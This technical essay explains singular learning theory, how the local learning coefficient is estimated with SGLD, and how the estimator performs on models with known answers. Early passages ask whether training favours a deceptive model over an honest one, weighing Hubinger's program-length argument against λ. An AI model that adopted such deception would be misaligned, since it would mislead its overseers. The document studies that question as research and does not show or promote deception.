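To build the code, sender and receiver agree on a finite list of models, chosen so that every model the network can express is within a tolerance ε of some entry. An entry gets a short code if many settings of the weights come within ε of it. One that accounts for a quarter of the parameter space needs 2 bits, and one that accounts for a millionth needs about 20. The best tolerance is proportional to 1/n, because a finer list uses bits on distinctions that n examples cannot support, and a coarser one lengthens the code for the data by more than it shortens the code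 for the model. The volume of settings within this tolerance shrinks like n^(−λ), so the description of the model is about λ log n long.

In the earlier example, the two solutions tie at 54,500 examples. At that point, describing solution A takes about 157 bits and describing solution B takes about 944. B's predictions save 0.0144 bits per example, which over 54,500 examples equals the extra length of B's description. Urdshals and colleagues explain in the same way why the preferred solution changes as n grows. They also compared estimates of λ with how coarsely language models' weights can be rounded.

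This description length is relative to an architecture because the code doesn't include the architecture. A solution that one architecture can express with loosely set weights has a short code there, but it may need a long code in another. Unlike Hubinger's bits of program length, this description length also grows with the amount of data. Suppose a network stores an objective as a fixed set of 10 yes-or-no choices. Getting them right reduces the region's volume by a factor of 2^10 regardless of the amount of data, which adds about 7 to the constant in the free energy and nothing to λ. A parameter that has to be set more precisely as the data accumulate adds 1/2 to λ. It is unclear from the safety arguments whether a more complicated objective would increase the constant or λ.

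Urdshals and colleagues call the assumption of independent examples a severe weakness for language, since each word depends on the words before it. For pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, they get around this by treating each block of text that the model reads at once as a single example. Their framework does not yet cover what models gain from later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Developers use those stages to give a model much of its character as an assistant, so this gap matters a great deal to arguments about goals.

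### When the longer program has the lower λ

In some settings we can compare λ directly with program length. A universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that runs any program written as a string of symbols on a tape. Suppose the machine sometimes misreads the program, and the parameters are the probabilities of misreading each symbol. A correct program read without errors is then the point where all these probabilities are zero. The loss is the squared difference between the probability the machine gives to each output and the correct probability.

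If misreading a symbol once makes the output wrong, the chance of a wrong output is proportional to the error probability u and the loss is proportional to u², so the symbol adds 1/2 to λ. If the program can recover from one misreading but not two, the chance is proportional to u² and the loss to u⁴, so the symbol adds only 1/4. In general, a symbol adds 1/(2s + 2) if the program can recover from at most s misreadings of it. A symbol that has no effect on the output adds nothing. Short programs therefore tend to have a lower λ, but so do programs that correct errors.

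For example, a program of 100 symbols, all of them essential, has λ = 50. Suppose 20 more symbols make the machine run the calculation three times, rereading the program each time, and take a majority vote. A single misreading of an original symbol then spoils only one run, and the other two outvote it. The original symbols now add 1/4 each to λ, and the voting symbols, which have no such protection, add 1/2 each, for a total of 35. The second program is 20% longer and takes about three times as long to run, but its λ is lower, so with equal loss and enough data, a Bayesian learner would prefer it.

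Nobody knows whether neural network training favours error correction in this way. But in this example, where code length and λ both have exact values, a shorter code does not imply a lower λ. So even if a deceptive model has the shorter code, as Hubinger argues, it does not follow that it has the lower λ.

### Skalse's criticism

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023), Joar Skalse raises the general form of this problem and argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. The theorems show that a Bayesian learner comes to favour regions with low λ. This means the learner favours simple functions only if low λ goes with simple functions, which depends entirely on how the architecture maps parameters to functions. Skalse calls the theory's result on generalisation "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand" because it establishes good performance only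 relative to the learner's own prior.

Skalse's example is a model that fits polynomials with 15 parameters. The coefficient of x⁴ is a single parameter, the coefficient of x³ is a product of two, and so on down to the constant term, which is a product of five. If the only data point is x = 1, y = 1, the functions 1, x, x², x³ and x⁴ all fit it. The constant function is the simplest, but Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lowest λ, because the products that give the other coefficients are all zero at that solution and many of their factors can vary freely.

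The example does not quite work. With one data point, the loss depends only on the sum of the five coefficients, and changing the first parameter always changes that sum, so λ is 1/2 at every solution. With enough data to determine the whole polynomial, each coefficient adds 1/2 to λ, and λ is at most 5/2 for both 1 and x⁴. The most degenerate settings for the two functions differ only in the multiplicity m, which is 7 for the constant function and 11 for x⁴. This difference favours x⁴, but by a power of log n instead of a power of n. Skalse's general point still holds, because a lookup table has a lower λ than a simple function in the dial-like model that Lau and colleagues built.

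Skalse further argues that classical learning theory already guarantees that well-behaved learners generalise when data are unlimited, so theorems about that limit do not explain the real puzzle, which is why networks generalise from limited data. He also doubts that the most degenerate points dominate in practice. With two parameters and the loss min(|x|, |y|), the low-loss settings form a cross whose centre is the most singular point, but a random walk spends most of its time elsewhere on the cross. The theorem does not cover this loss because it has sharp creases, and the losses of ReLU networks also have creases.

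In the discussion that followed, Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on singular learning theory, separated two questions. The first is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, which he thinks the theory comes close to answering. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. He wrote that the theory is far from answering this, though it reduces the question to why networks have a low λ on such data. Skalse replied that he could not have described his own criticism better. Murfet also accepted that some readers had come to believe the theory answered both questions.

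Other replies defended the measure. In *A comment by Patrick Foré, professor from University of Amsterdam*, Foré points out that λ already depends on how parameters map to functions, the data distribution and the prior. He adds that the expected generalisation error of a Bayesian learner approaches λ/n, so the theory does have implications for generalisation, though not for networks trained in the usual way. Another participant noted that program length also depends on the choice of language. Changing the language shifts every program length by at most a constant. The same participant suggested that a similar relation might hold for λ between architectures, but called this a wild conjecture.

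Skalse thinks that low λ is almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks, but he objects that this is an added assumption and that granting it makes the theory unnecessary. His objection is strongest against attempts to predict from theory alone which solution has the lower λ. If researchers could measure λ at an honest solution and a deceptive one in the same network, they could compare the two without assuming anything about program length.

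### From posteriors to gradient descent

None of this yet involves gradient descent, the algorithm that developers use. Skalse does not consider this a serious gap, because he thinks experiments show that gradient descent behaves much like Bayesian sampling. A supporter of the theory disagreed in the comments. Networks that could learn a general rule for addition with remainders sometimes memorise their examples instead, and the supporter thought that only a difference between sampling and gradient descent could explain this. Skalse answered that memorising solutions also have some posterior probability, so even a Bayesian learner would sometimes find them. Settling the disagreement would require comparing how often gradient descent reaches each solution with that solution's posterior probability.

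Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison, though not of frequencies, in a network small enough to analyse by hand. The network has to reconstruct six inputs, only one of which is active at a time, after passing them through two hidden units. Each input has two weights, which can be drawn as an arrow in the plane. Chen and colleagues proved that certain regular polygons are critical points, where the slope of the loss is zero. In the pentagon, five arrows point to the corners of a regular pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In the hexagon, the network represents all six inputs.

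Here λ is half the number of directions that affect the loss. The network has 12 weights and 6 biases. Rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the loss, which leaves 17 directions for the hexagon, so λ = 8.5. In the pentagon, the two weights and the bias of the unused input can also vary freely, so λ = 7. The pentagon has a loss of 0.0687 and the hexagon 0.0482. As with solutions A and B, the solution with the lower λ has the higher loss, so the posterior should move from the pentagon to the hexagon as n grows.

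Chen and colleagues drew samples from the posterior for ten datasets at each n and classified them by shape. The hexagon became more common than the pentagon between 600 and 700 examples, and their calculation had predicted about 600. With the published losses, the two leading terms alone would instead put the tie at about 445 examples, or about 1,010 if the squared error is halved, as it is in the network's probability model. In either case, a difference of about 3 in the remaining terms would account for the discrepancy. Such small corrections matter because λ log n differs by only about 10 between the two shapes at this size. The classification became unreliable below 400 examples, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading much into the results there.

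They then trained the same network with SGD on 1,000 examples. Some runs began near a high-loss square configuration, and 400 others began at samples from the posterior for n = 100. The loss fell in steps, with plateaus at the values of the known critical points, and the estimated λ rose with each drop. The estimates were negative for the most degenerate points, so only the order of the estimates is meaningful. SGD thus moved from solutions with high loss and low λ to solutions with lower loss and higher λ. The posterior does the same as n grows, and so did the small transformers of Carroll and colleagues.

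But SGD did not always move to the solution that the posterior favoured. Chen and colleagues never saw it move from the pentagon to the hexagon, although the posterior already favoured the hexagon with 1,000 examples. They suggest that the move may be possible but very unlikely at any one step. The free energies of two regions do not depend on how far apart the regions are or whether high loss separates them. Chen and colleagues therefore propose the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, under which, if training jumps from one solution to another, the posterior should have a transition between the same two solutions at some n. Their analysis supported this for all but two of the jumps they observed, and was inconclusive for those two. If the hypothesis is right, we can use Bayesian preferences to tell which jumps are possible, but training may not make them.

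*Almost Bayesian* (2025) uses the theory of diffusion to address the gap between SGD and Bayesian learning. Late in training, the weights drift away from their earlier values more slowly than an ordinary random walk would. The paper models this drift with a modified diffusion equation and solves it for the distribution that SGD settles into. In suitable units, the probability of a setting of the weights is proportional to exp(−L/D), where L is the loss and D measures how freely SGD moves in that part of the landscape. The likelihood part of the Bayesian posterior is exp(−nL), so SGD behaves like a Bayesian learner that has 1/D examples instead of n. D depends on the local learning coefficient λ and on how much of the low-loss region SGD can actually reach. The paper reports supporting experiments on several models and datasets.

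The derivation assumes large batches, noise that is about equally strong in every direction late in training, and a distribution that has stopped changing. It also assumes that λ is roughly constant throughout the region, which doesn't hold for a region containing two solutions with different values of λ. The result therefore describes how SGD spreads out around A or around B, but can't be used to predict which of them it reaches. That depends on where training starts and what lies between the two solutions, neither of which is in the free energy formula.

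## How the coefficient is estimated from a checkpoint

We can't measure the low-loss volume around a checkpoint w* by trying points at random, because in a space with millions of dimensions almost all of them have a high loss. Researchers instead start at the checkpoint, move the weights randomly under a rule that favours low loss, and record how much the loss rises on average. This average rise gives an estimate of the local learning coefficient (LLC, λ). In a degenerate region, the weights can move a long way with little rise in loss, so the estimate is low.

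### From free energy to an average loss

Suppose we sample weights near w* with probability proportional to exp(−nβL), where L is the loss, n is the number of training examples, and β > 0 is the inverse temperature. At β = 1, this distribution is the Bayesian posterior with a flat prior. A smaller β weakens the preference for low loss, as if there were only nβ examples.

By the volume law with m = 1, the volume of settings whose excess loss is close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). Each of these settings has a probability proportional to exp(−nβε). Their product is a gamma distribution for ε with mean λ/(nβ), so multiplying the average excess loss by nβ gives λ.

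This calculation assumes that we know the population loss. In practice we have only the training loss L_n, and its random fluctuations matter most at the bottom of a valley, where the excess loss is tiny. In 2013, Watanabe proposed setting β to 1/log n, which moves the draws up to losses about log n times further above the minimum. He called the average of n × L_n over these draws the widely applicable Bayesian information criterion (WBIC), and proved that it matches the free energy in its leading terms:

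WBIC = nL_n(w*) + λ log n + a random error of order √(λ log n).

Takio and Suzuki (2025), in *Estimation of the Learning Coefficient Using Empirical Loss*, state a version for any β proportional to 1/log n. The free energy itself is very hard to compute, but a sampler can approximate an average. Rearranging the formula gives the estimator that Lau and colleagues use:

λ̂ = nβ × (mean loss over the draws − loss at the checkpoint), with β = 1/log n.

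The random error in λ̂ shrinks only as 1/√(log n), so increasing the number of examples from 10,000 to a million reduces it by about 18%.

Watanabe's result concerns the whole parameter space, so a sampler would have to find the best settings wherever they are. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) describes this as far more difficult for large models. Lau and colleagues keep the draws near the checkpoint by adding a penalty on distance, which gives the localized tempered posterior:

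p(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2) × ‖w − w*‖²).

Here ‖w − w*‖ is the distance from the checkpoint and γ is the localization strength. The penalty is a soft substitute for the ball in the definition of the LLC. Lau and colleagues show that the WBIC argument still holds for this distribution. They only conjecture that the resulting coefficient equals the LLC, under conditions on γ that they have not worked out. Some condition is necessary because the penalty never rules out any setting of the weights. With γ fixed and enough data, the distribution would shift to any region with a lower loss, however far away.

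### The sampling algorithm

The usual sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011. Each step changes the weights as follows:

w_new = w − (η/2) × [nβ × g + γ × (w − w*)] + √η × z.

Here η is the step size, g is the gradient of the average loss on a small batch of examples, and z is a fresh vector of independent standard normal numbers. The gradient term pushes the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back to the checkpoint, and the noise keeps them from settling at a minimum. This version leaves out the original method's step-size schedule, according to *devinterp.optim package*, the documentation for software from Timaeus, a research organisation that works on the LLC. Since η stays constant, the error from taking finite steps doesn't shrink as the chain gets longer.

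An estimate involves six steps:

1. Choose the dataset and the loss, normally the ones from training, and compute the checkpoint's average loss precisely.
2. Choose β, γ, η, the batch size, the number of steps and the number of chains, usually after some trial runs.
3. Start several chains at w*, each with different random numbers, and run SGLD. Record the batch loss at every step, which costs nothing extra because computing the gradient already requires it.
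4. Discard the burn-in, the early part of each chain in which the loss is still rising.
5. Average the remaining losses, subtract the checkpoint's loss and multiply by nβ.
6. Check that the loss has levelled off, that the chains agree, and that moderate changes to the settings make little difference. If not, return to step 2.

The checkpoint's loss needs to be precise in step 1 because nβ multiplies any error in it. With n = 10,000, nβ is about 1,086, so an error of 0.01 in the loss changes λ̂ by about 11. According to Timaeus' *devinterp.slt package*, version 1 of its software by default averages this loss over only as many batches as there are chains.

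SGLD is not generally guaranteed to sample from the right distribution here. *From Global to Local* (2025) points out that existing proofs of global convergence rely on assumptions that probably fail for neural networks, and that negative results make such convergence unlikely in degenerate landscapes. Sampling near one checkpoint is less demanding, but researchers still have to test whether it works.

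### What the localization strength hides

We can calculate the effect of γ exactly when the loss is quadratic. Suppose the excess loss in one direction is ½hu², where u is the distance moved and h is the curvature. The localized posterior for u is then a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/(nβh + γ). The average excess loss is ½h times this variance, and multiplying by nβ gives

λ̂ = ½ × nβh / (nβh + γ).

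The true contribution of any such direction to λ is 0.5. The estimate approaches 0.5 when nβh is much larger than γ, and is 0.25 when they are equal. With n = 10,000 and β = 1/log n, the estimates are as follows.

| Curvature h | γ = 1 | γ = 100 | γ = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4995 | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.0005 | 0.000005 |

As γ increases, weakly curved directions disappear from the estimate first. Directions in which the loss is even flatter, such as u⁴, can lose more. The true λ for u⁴ is 0.25, and numerical integration of the localized posterior gives about 0.247 at γ = 1 but only 0.10, or 40% of the true value, at γ = 100. A direction with h = 1 keeps 92% of its value at γ = 100.

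This can reverse a comparison between two solutions. Suppose one solution has 100 directions with h = 1, another has 200 directions with h = 0.01, and all other directions are perfectly flat. Their true coefficients are 50 and 100. With γ = 1 the estimates are 50 and 92, which is the right order, but with γ = 100 they are 46 and 10. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* found that γ strongly affects the estimate for a single trained model, and advises using the same settings when comparing estimates. Both solutions have the same settings here, but the order is still wrong at γ = 100. Repeating the comparison at several values of γ would show that the order depends on γ.

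A finite γ also makes the estimate depend on the scale of the weights, although the LLC itself does not. In the earlier example with the loss (ab − 1)², the LLC is 1/2 both at a = b = 1 and at a = 10, b = 0.1. With n = 10,000 and γ = 10,000, the estimate is about 0.15 at the first point and about 0.48 at the second.

### Step size, chain length and number of chains

The quadratic case also shows how a poorly chosen step size causes errors. With k = nβh + γ, SGLD run for many steps overestimates the direction's contribution by a factor of 1/(1 − ηk/4), and the chain diverges if ηk reaches 4. Starting from the checkpoint, the contribution takes about 2.3/(ηk) steps to reach 90% of its final value. The most strongly curved direction therefore limits the step size, and the most weakly curved one determines how long the chain has to be.

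For example, suppose nβ = 1,086, γ = 100, and the curvatures range from 0.01 to 100. A step size of 10⁻⁶ overestimates the steepest direction's contribution by 3%, but the weakest direction takes about 20,800 steps to reach 90% of its long-run value. A step size of 10⁻⁵ cuts this to about 2,080 steps but raises the overestimate to 37%.

Lau and colleagues consider the step size the most important setting. They recommend checking it with the acceptance probability from the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), a sampler that accepts or rejects each proposed step to correct numerical error. With SGLD, researchers compute this probability only as a diagnostic and do not reject any steps. Lau and colleagues aim for an average between 0.9 and 0.95. A lower average indicates numerical error and means the step size should be reduced, although their appendix appears to reverse this advice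 by mistake. A high average does not show that the chain is long enough, because the average is also high when the chain hardly moves.

To check the length, they plot the loss over the chain. The loss should be flat before averaging begins, since even a slow upward slope can mean the estimate is much too low. In their experiments on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinearities, they discarded the first 90% of each chain.

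Even a perfect sampler gives noisy draws. Under the gamma distribution above, the excess loss multiplied by nβ has a standard deviation of √λ. If λ is 100, one draw has a standard deviation of 10, and the mean of 100 independent draws has a standard error of 1. Successive SGLD steps are strongly correlated, so thousands of steps may carry no more information than a few dozen independent draws.

Running several chains, typically four or eight, helps measure this uncertainty. But all the chains start at the same point, so their estimates may agree only because none of the chains has moved far.

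### Inverse temperature and batch size

In theory, β should be 1/log n, but this value is hard to use with large datasets. nβ grows almost as fast as n, so the step size η has to shrink to keep the chain stable. Noise in the batch gradients also becomes a problem. In each step it adds a variance of η²(nβ)²s²/(4m) to a weight, compared with η from the intended noise, where m is now the batch size and s² is the variance of the weight's gradient across single examples.

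When s² = 1, m = 500 and η = 10⁻⁶, the unintended variance is less than a thousandth of the intended variance with 10,000 examples, but about 190 times as large with 10 million. Reducing η in proportion to the increase in nβ lowers the latter ratio to about 0.34, which would still inflate the estimate by about a third. Larger batches reduce the problem but require more compute per step.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) sets nβ to m/log m, using the batch size m instead of n. With batches of 1,024 examples, nβ is about 148 regardless of the dataset's size. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (2025) also reports that other values of β are often more convenient because the sampler behaves better with them.

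Lowering nβ makes the estimate describe the landscape at a higher loss. An estimate of 50 at nβ = 1,086 means that the draws had an average loss 0.046 above the checkpoint's. The same estimate at nβ = 30 means that their average loss was 1.67 above the checkpoint's, where a network may be doing a very different computation. A fixed nβ also falls outside the WBIC theorem, which requires nβ to keep growing with the amount of data. Because the quadratic formula depends on the ratio of nβh to γ, lowering nβ without lowering γ also hides more of the weakly curved directions.

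### Preconditioned sampling

A single step size works poorly when curvature differs greatly between directions. Preconditioned SGLD gives each weight its own step size, usually by dividing η by a running average of the size of that weight's recent gradients. Weights with consistently larger gradients therefore get smaller steps. The variance of the noise has to change by the same factor, or the sampler would draw from a different distribution. If the scaling changes as the chain moves, exact sampling also requires a correction term.

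In the earlier example with curvatures from 0.01 to 100, an ideal step size for each direction would let every direction reach 90% of its final value in about 21 steps instead of 20,800. Actual preconditioners gain less because they use gradients instead of curvature and rescale individual weights, while a network's steep and flat directions usually combine many weights. If squared gradients are proportional to curvature, which is roughly true for a log-probability loss near a good fit, dividing step sizes by the size of the gradient reduces a 10,000-fold spread in curvature to a 100-fold spread.

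### Why estimates can be negative

The true λ is always positive, but λ̂ is negative whenever the draws have a lower average loss than the checkpoint. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Barajas-Solano, 2026) explains that the chain must have spent much of its time at settings with lower loss than the checkpoint, so the checkpoint was not a minimum of the loss.

In the quadratic case with a small γ, if a checkpoint's loss is δ above its local minimum, the estimate is too low by nβ × δ. Suppose the true λ is 50 and nβ is 1,086. If training stopped 0.05 above the minimum, the estimate is about −4. If it stopped 0.02 above, the estimate is about 28, which looks plausible but is too low by almost half. A positive estimate therefore doesn't show that training had finished. When λ̂ rises during training, part of the rise may come from the checkpoint getting closer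 to a minimum.

Barajas-Solano warns that, for small networks trained to solve a heat equation, the low estimates at early checkpoints may come from incomplete training. Shrinking the assumed error in the network's output from 1 to 0.01, which multiplies the loss by 10,000, often produced negative estimates. This fits the formula, because multiplying the loss by 10,000 has the same effect as multiplying nβ by 10,000.

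His final estimates were consistently about 9.5, which he interprets as a sign of a very flat region. But he used 256 data points and γ = 1, so nβ was only about 46, and directions with curvature well below 0.02 would have added little to the estimate. The true coefficient could therefore be considerably higher.

A checkpoint can also be a local minimum that the chain leaves for a region of lower loss. Chen and colleagues obtained negative estimates because chains that started at a high-loss solution could drop to a lower-loss one. They couldn't know in advance which solutions a training run would visit, so they used the same settings throughout. When they estimated λ at known solutions, they chose a step size for each group of solutions so that most chains stayed near the solution where they started.

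A smaller step, a shorter chain or a larger γ can keep a chain from leaving the neighborhood of the checkpoint, but each can also make the estimate too low. In one set of experiments, Lau and colleagues removed negative estimates and diverging chains by hand, and reported that these were too rare to affect the curves. If they were common, removing them could bias a comparison between two solutions, because it would raise the average estimate for whichever solution the chains left more often.

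### Estimates for part of a network or part of the data

A single LLC for a whole network cannot show which part of the network is complex. Wang and colleagues introduce two refined versions in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024). The weight-refined LLC varies only some of the weights and holds the rest at their checkpoint values. The data-refined LLC measures the loss on chosen data, such as computer code, instead of the full training distribution.

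They applied both mainly to attention heads, the components of a transformer that carry information between positions in a text. The networks were small transformers with two layers of these heads and no other processing layers. By the end of training, heads that followed simple rules, such as matching brackets, had lower weight-refined estimates than heads that had memorised common word sequences.

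Weight-refined coefficients do not add up to the coefficient of the whole network. For example, with the loss (u + v)², the coefficient is 1/2 whether u, v or both are allowed to vary. A checkpoint that minimises the training loss may not minimise the loss on a selected part of the data, so a data-refined estimate can be too low or negative for the reason above.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns by acting and receiving rewards, so there are no correct answers to compare its outputs with. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) replaces the loss in the formula for λ̂ with regret, which is the best achievable expected reward minus the network's expected reward at its current weights. The rest of the formula is the same.

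The data are harder to handle because an agent with different weights acts differently and so encounters different situations. Elliott and colleagues reuse recorded episodes and weight each one by the probability of its actions under the new weights divided by their probability under the weights that generated it. The environment's probabilities cancel in this ratio, so the calculation doesn't require them. But the ratio is a product over all actions, so it can grow quickly. If each of 100 actions becomes 5% more likely, the episode's weight rises to about 131, and a few episodes can dominate the average.

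Their theorem extends the free energy formula to this setting, provided that no episode can earn more than the best expected reward from its starting position. This holds if the environment has no randomness and the network can represent an optimal strategy. They used preconditioned SGLD to test the method on a network that steers a mouse to a piece of cheese on a grid. Across 25 training runs, the average estimate was 28 while the mouse moved up or left at random, 126 once it headed for the corner and passed through the cheese when it could, and 329 when it went straight to the cheese.

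### Estimators that do not use the checkpoint's loss

Subtracting the checkpoint's loss causes the negative estimates, but some estimators don't subtract it. Watanabe's original method computes WBIC at two inverse temperatures, β₁ and β₂, and takes the difference, which cancels the unknown minimum loss. Dividing that difference by 1/β₁ − 1/β₂ gives the estimate. Imai uses the variance of the sampled losses instead of their average. The gamma distribution has variance λ/(nβ)², so multiplying the sampled variance by (nβ)² gives λ.

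In February 2025, Takio and Suzuki proposed a third method. They average the model's predictions over the Bayesian posterior at β = 1, then subtract the training loss of that averaged prediction. They tested the method by fitting a mixture of two Poisson distributions to data drawn from a single one, a case where the true λ is 0.75. With 750 observations, their estimates averaged 0.758 with a variance of 0.0043. Imai's method averaged 0.754, slightly closer to the true value, but had a variance of 0.0172. The variance of Watanabe's method ranged from 0.007 to 0.053, depending on the two temperatures used.

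These tests used models with at most three parameters and did not include the estimator of Lau and colleagues. The new method needs draws at β = 1 as well as at β = 1/log n. In a large network, sampling at β = 1 worsens the problems with step size and gradient noise, so the new method's lower variance might not carry over.

### Computing cost and software

One SGLD step takes about as much compute as one training step with the same batch size, so the total compute depends mostly on the number of steps. Lau and colleagues used chains of 10,000 steps for their smallest deep linear networks and 50,000 for those with 100,000 parameters or more. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) used eight chains of 4,000 steps for each estimate and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each chain. With batches of 1,024, nβ = 30 and γ = 0.01, the estimates for each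 training run took roughly one hour on a TPU, a chip for machine learning. The step size came from a preliminary search for a range where changing it had little effect on the estimate.

Estimating the LLC repeatedly during training can take more computation than the training itself. In one image-classification experiment, Lau and colleagues trained a network for 30,000 steps with batches of 512 and estimated the LLC every 1,000 steps, using chains of 3,000 steps with batches of 2,048. Even with one chain per estimate, the sampling processed about 12 times as many images as the training did. Searching for good sampling settings takes still more computation.

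Timaeus maintains devinterp, a Python library that automates much of the work. *DevInterp* (Snell, Wind and colleagues, 2026) describes version 2.0. The library's main function takes a language model and a dataset, runs the chains, and returns the estimate for each chain, their average, and the loss at every step. The library can restrict sampling to a layer or an attention head in more than 85 types of model. It also stores the loss for every token (a word or part of a word), so researchers can reuse one sampling run for several analyses. Users can supply their own loss function, but the standard interface assumes a model that predicts the next token in sequences of equal length.

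Users of the library still have to choose settings. Its introductory example uses four chains of 200 draws, with nβ = 30 and a step size of 0.001. With plain SGLD, one step per draw, no burn-in and no localization, an estimate with these settings would recover about 83% of the contribution of a direction with curvature 1, but only 3% for a curvature of 0.01. Van Wingerden, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) called LLC estimation "more of an art than a science" in the notes to an earlier version of *DevInterp*. The notes to version 2.0 omit that phrase but still warn that all sampling is sensitive to the settings, and refer users to a separate guide for choosing them.

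## Tests of the estimator on models with known answers

A sampler will return a number for almost any network, so researchers have tested the estimator on networks whose true local learning coefficient (LLC, λ) they can calculate. The estimates can be judged by three standards. An estimate is accurate if it is close to the true value. A set of estimates is correctly ordered if networks with lower estimates have lower true coefficients. An estimate is repeatable if running the sampler again gives nearly the same number.

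In the earlier example, solutions A and B have true coefficients of 10 and 60. If a sampler returned 5 and 30 every time, the estimates would be repeatable and correctly ordered, and they would correctly identify A as the preferred solution when the losses are equal. But with a loss difference of 0.01, they would put the tie between A and B at about 25,000 samples instead of 54,500.

### Exact coefficients for linear networks

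Most of the tests use deep linear networks, which multiply their input by one matrix after another. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the network's loss has degenerate minima because many sets of matrices have the same product. Miki Aoyagi published an exact formula for the learning coefficient of these networks in 2024.

A network with ten inputs, two hidden units and five outputs has 30 weights, so a regular model of the same size would have λ = 15. If the correct map has rank 1, one hidden unit is enough to compute it. A 5-by-10 matrix of rank 1 can vary in 5 + 10 − 1 = 14 independent directions while keeping that rank. The loss rises quadratically in each direction, so together they contribute 14/2 = 7 to λ.

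The spare hidden unit affects the output only through the product of its outgoing and incoming weights. After a change of coordinates that removes the directions already counted, a vector u of four outgoing weights and a vector v of nine incoming weights remain, and they add |u|²|v|² to the loss. Most of the volume where this term is below ε has u within about √ε of zero, so the volume is proportional to ε^(4/2). The spare unit therefore contributes 2, and λ = 9. The other three directions have no effect on the loss.

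For the general formula, let r be the rank of the correct map, let H₀ and H_M be the numbers of inputs and outputs, and define the spare size of each layer as its width minus r. Only the layers with the smallest spare sizes matter. They form a set of ℓ + 1 layers, whose spare sizes add up to S. S must be at least ℓ times the largest spare size in the set and less than ℓ times the smallest one outside it. Then

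λ = r(H₀ + H_M − r)/2 + P/2 − (ℓ − 1)S²/(4ℓ) + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ),

where P is the sum of the products of all pairs of spare sizes in the set, and a is S − ℓ(⌈S/ℓ⌉ − 1), with ⌈ ⌉ meaning rounded up. In the example, the spare sizes are 9, 1 and 4. The set contains the 1 and the 4, so ℓ = 1, the last two terms vanish, and λ = 7 + 4/2 = 9. Inserting a second hidden layer of two units adds four weights but lowers λ to 7.5, because it is now enough for a single spare weight between the hidden layers to be near zero.

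In *Dead-Direction Signatures*, Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026) trained networks with ten inputs, two hidden units and five outputs on a map of rank 1, and estimated the local learning coefficient at 8.98.

Aoyagi's formula gives the global coefficient, which is the lowest λ among all the best settings of the weights, so a particular setting can have a higher λ. In the example, λ is 9 if the spare unit's outgoing weights are zero and its incoming weights are not. If instead the incoming weights are zero and the outgoing weights are not, nine weights have to stay near zero rather than four, and λ is 7 + 9/2 = 11.5. A perfect estimate of 11.5 would then appear to be 28% too high when compared with the formula's value of 9. The large tests described below can produce such cases because they generate networks by lowering the rank of randomly chosen matrices. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient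 at Scale* acknowledges that the local and global values may differ, whereas *From Global to Local* treats the formula as giving the local value.

### Networks of up to 100 million parameters

Zach Furman and Edmund Lau ran the first large test in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale*. They generated random linear networks in six size classes and compared the estimates with Aoyagi's values. Lau and colleagues also report this test.

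| Approximate parameters | Layers | Layer widths | Step size | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1 × 10⁻⁷ | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 54 |

Each network labelled its own training data, without added noise, and the chains started at the weights that had produced the labels. These weights were therefore an exact minimum, which rules out the negative estimates caused by incomplete training. The datasets had 100,000 examples for the two smallest classes of network and a million for the others. The localization strength γ was 1, and the inverse temperature β was 1/log n, as the theory requires.

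Furman and Lau conclude that the estimates recovered the true coefficients in all six classes. They plot the errors but give no summary number. In a second experiment, they trained each network with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) for 50,000 steps, then estimated λ at the final parameters. The estimates were still accurate, which makes the result more relevant to practice.

The test was lenient in that it left out chains that diverged and produced no estimate. The largest size class had fewer networks because of these failures and limited computing resources. Furman and Lau also tuned the sampler once per size class instead of once per network, and some networks had low acceptance probabilities, a sign that the step size was too large for them.

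Randomness in the dataset should cause little error at this scale. By a theorem of Watanabe's, the variance of an ideal estimate is at most about λ/(2 log n) when the network can represent the true distribution. For λ = 1,000 and a million examples, the standard deviation is therefore at most about 6, or 0.6% of λ. Larger errors must come mainly from the sampler or from the gap between the local and global coefficients.

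Furman and Lau also tested a small nonlinear network with two hidden layers of 20 ReLU units. Its true λ is unknown, so they compared SGLD, the usual sampler, with MALA, which they ran on the full dataset at every step. The two gave nearly identical estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples, and SGLD was much faster on the large ones. The agreement suggests that SGLD's small batches added little error here, but the comparison can't detect errors that both samplers share, such as those from chains that are too short.

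Another experiment rescaled two adjacent layers of a ReLU network by factors spanning eight orders of magnitude, which leaves both the function and the true λ unchanged. The estimate also stayed the same, but the step size of each weight was set by hand to compensate for the rescaling. In practice nobody knows the right compensation in advance, so the sampler has to estimate it.

### Rising estimates with a constant λ

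In their last experiment, Furman and Lau tracked linear networks with five inputs and five outputs through training. When the initial weights are very small, such a network learns the components of its target one at a time, and its loss falls in steps. At each checkpoint, they replaced the correct labels with the network's own outputs, so the checkpoint was an exact minimum. The estimated λ rose each time the loss fell.

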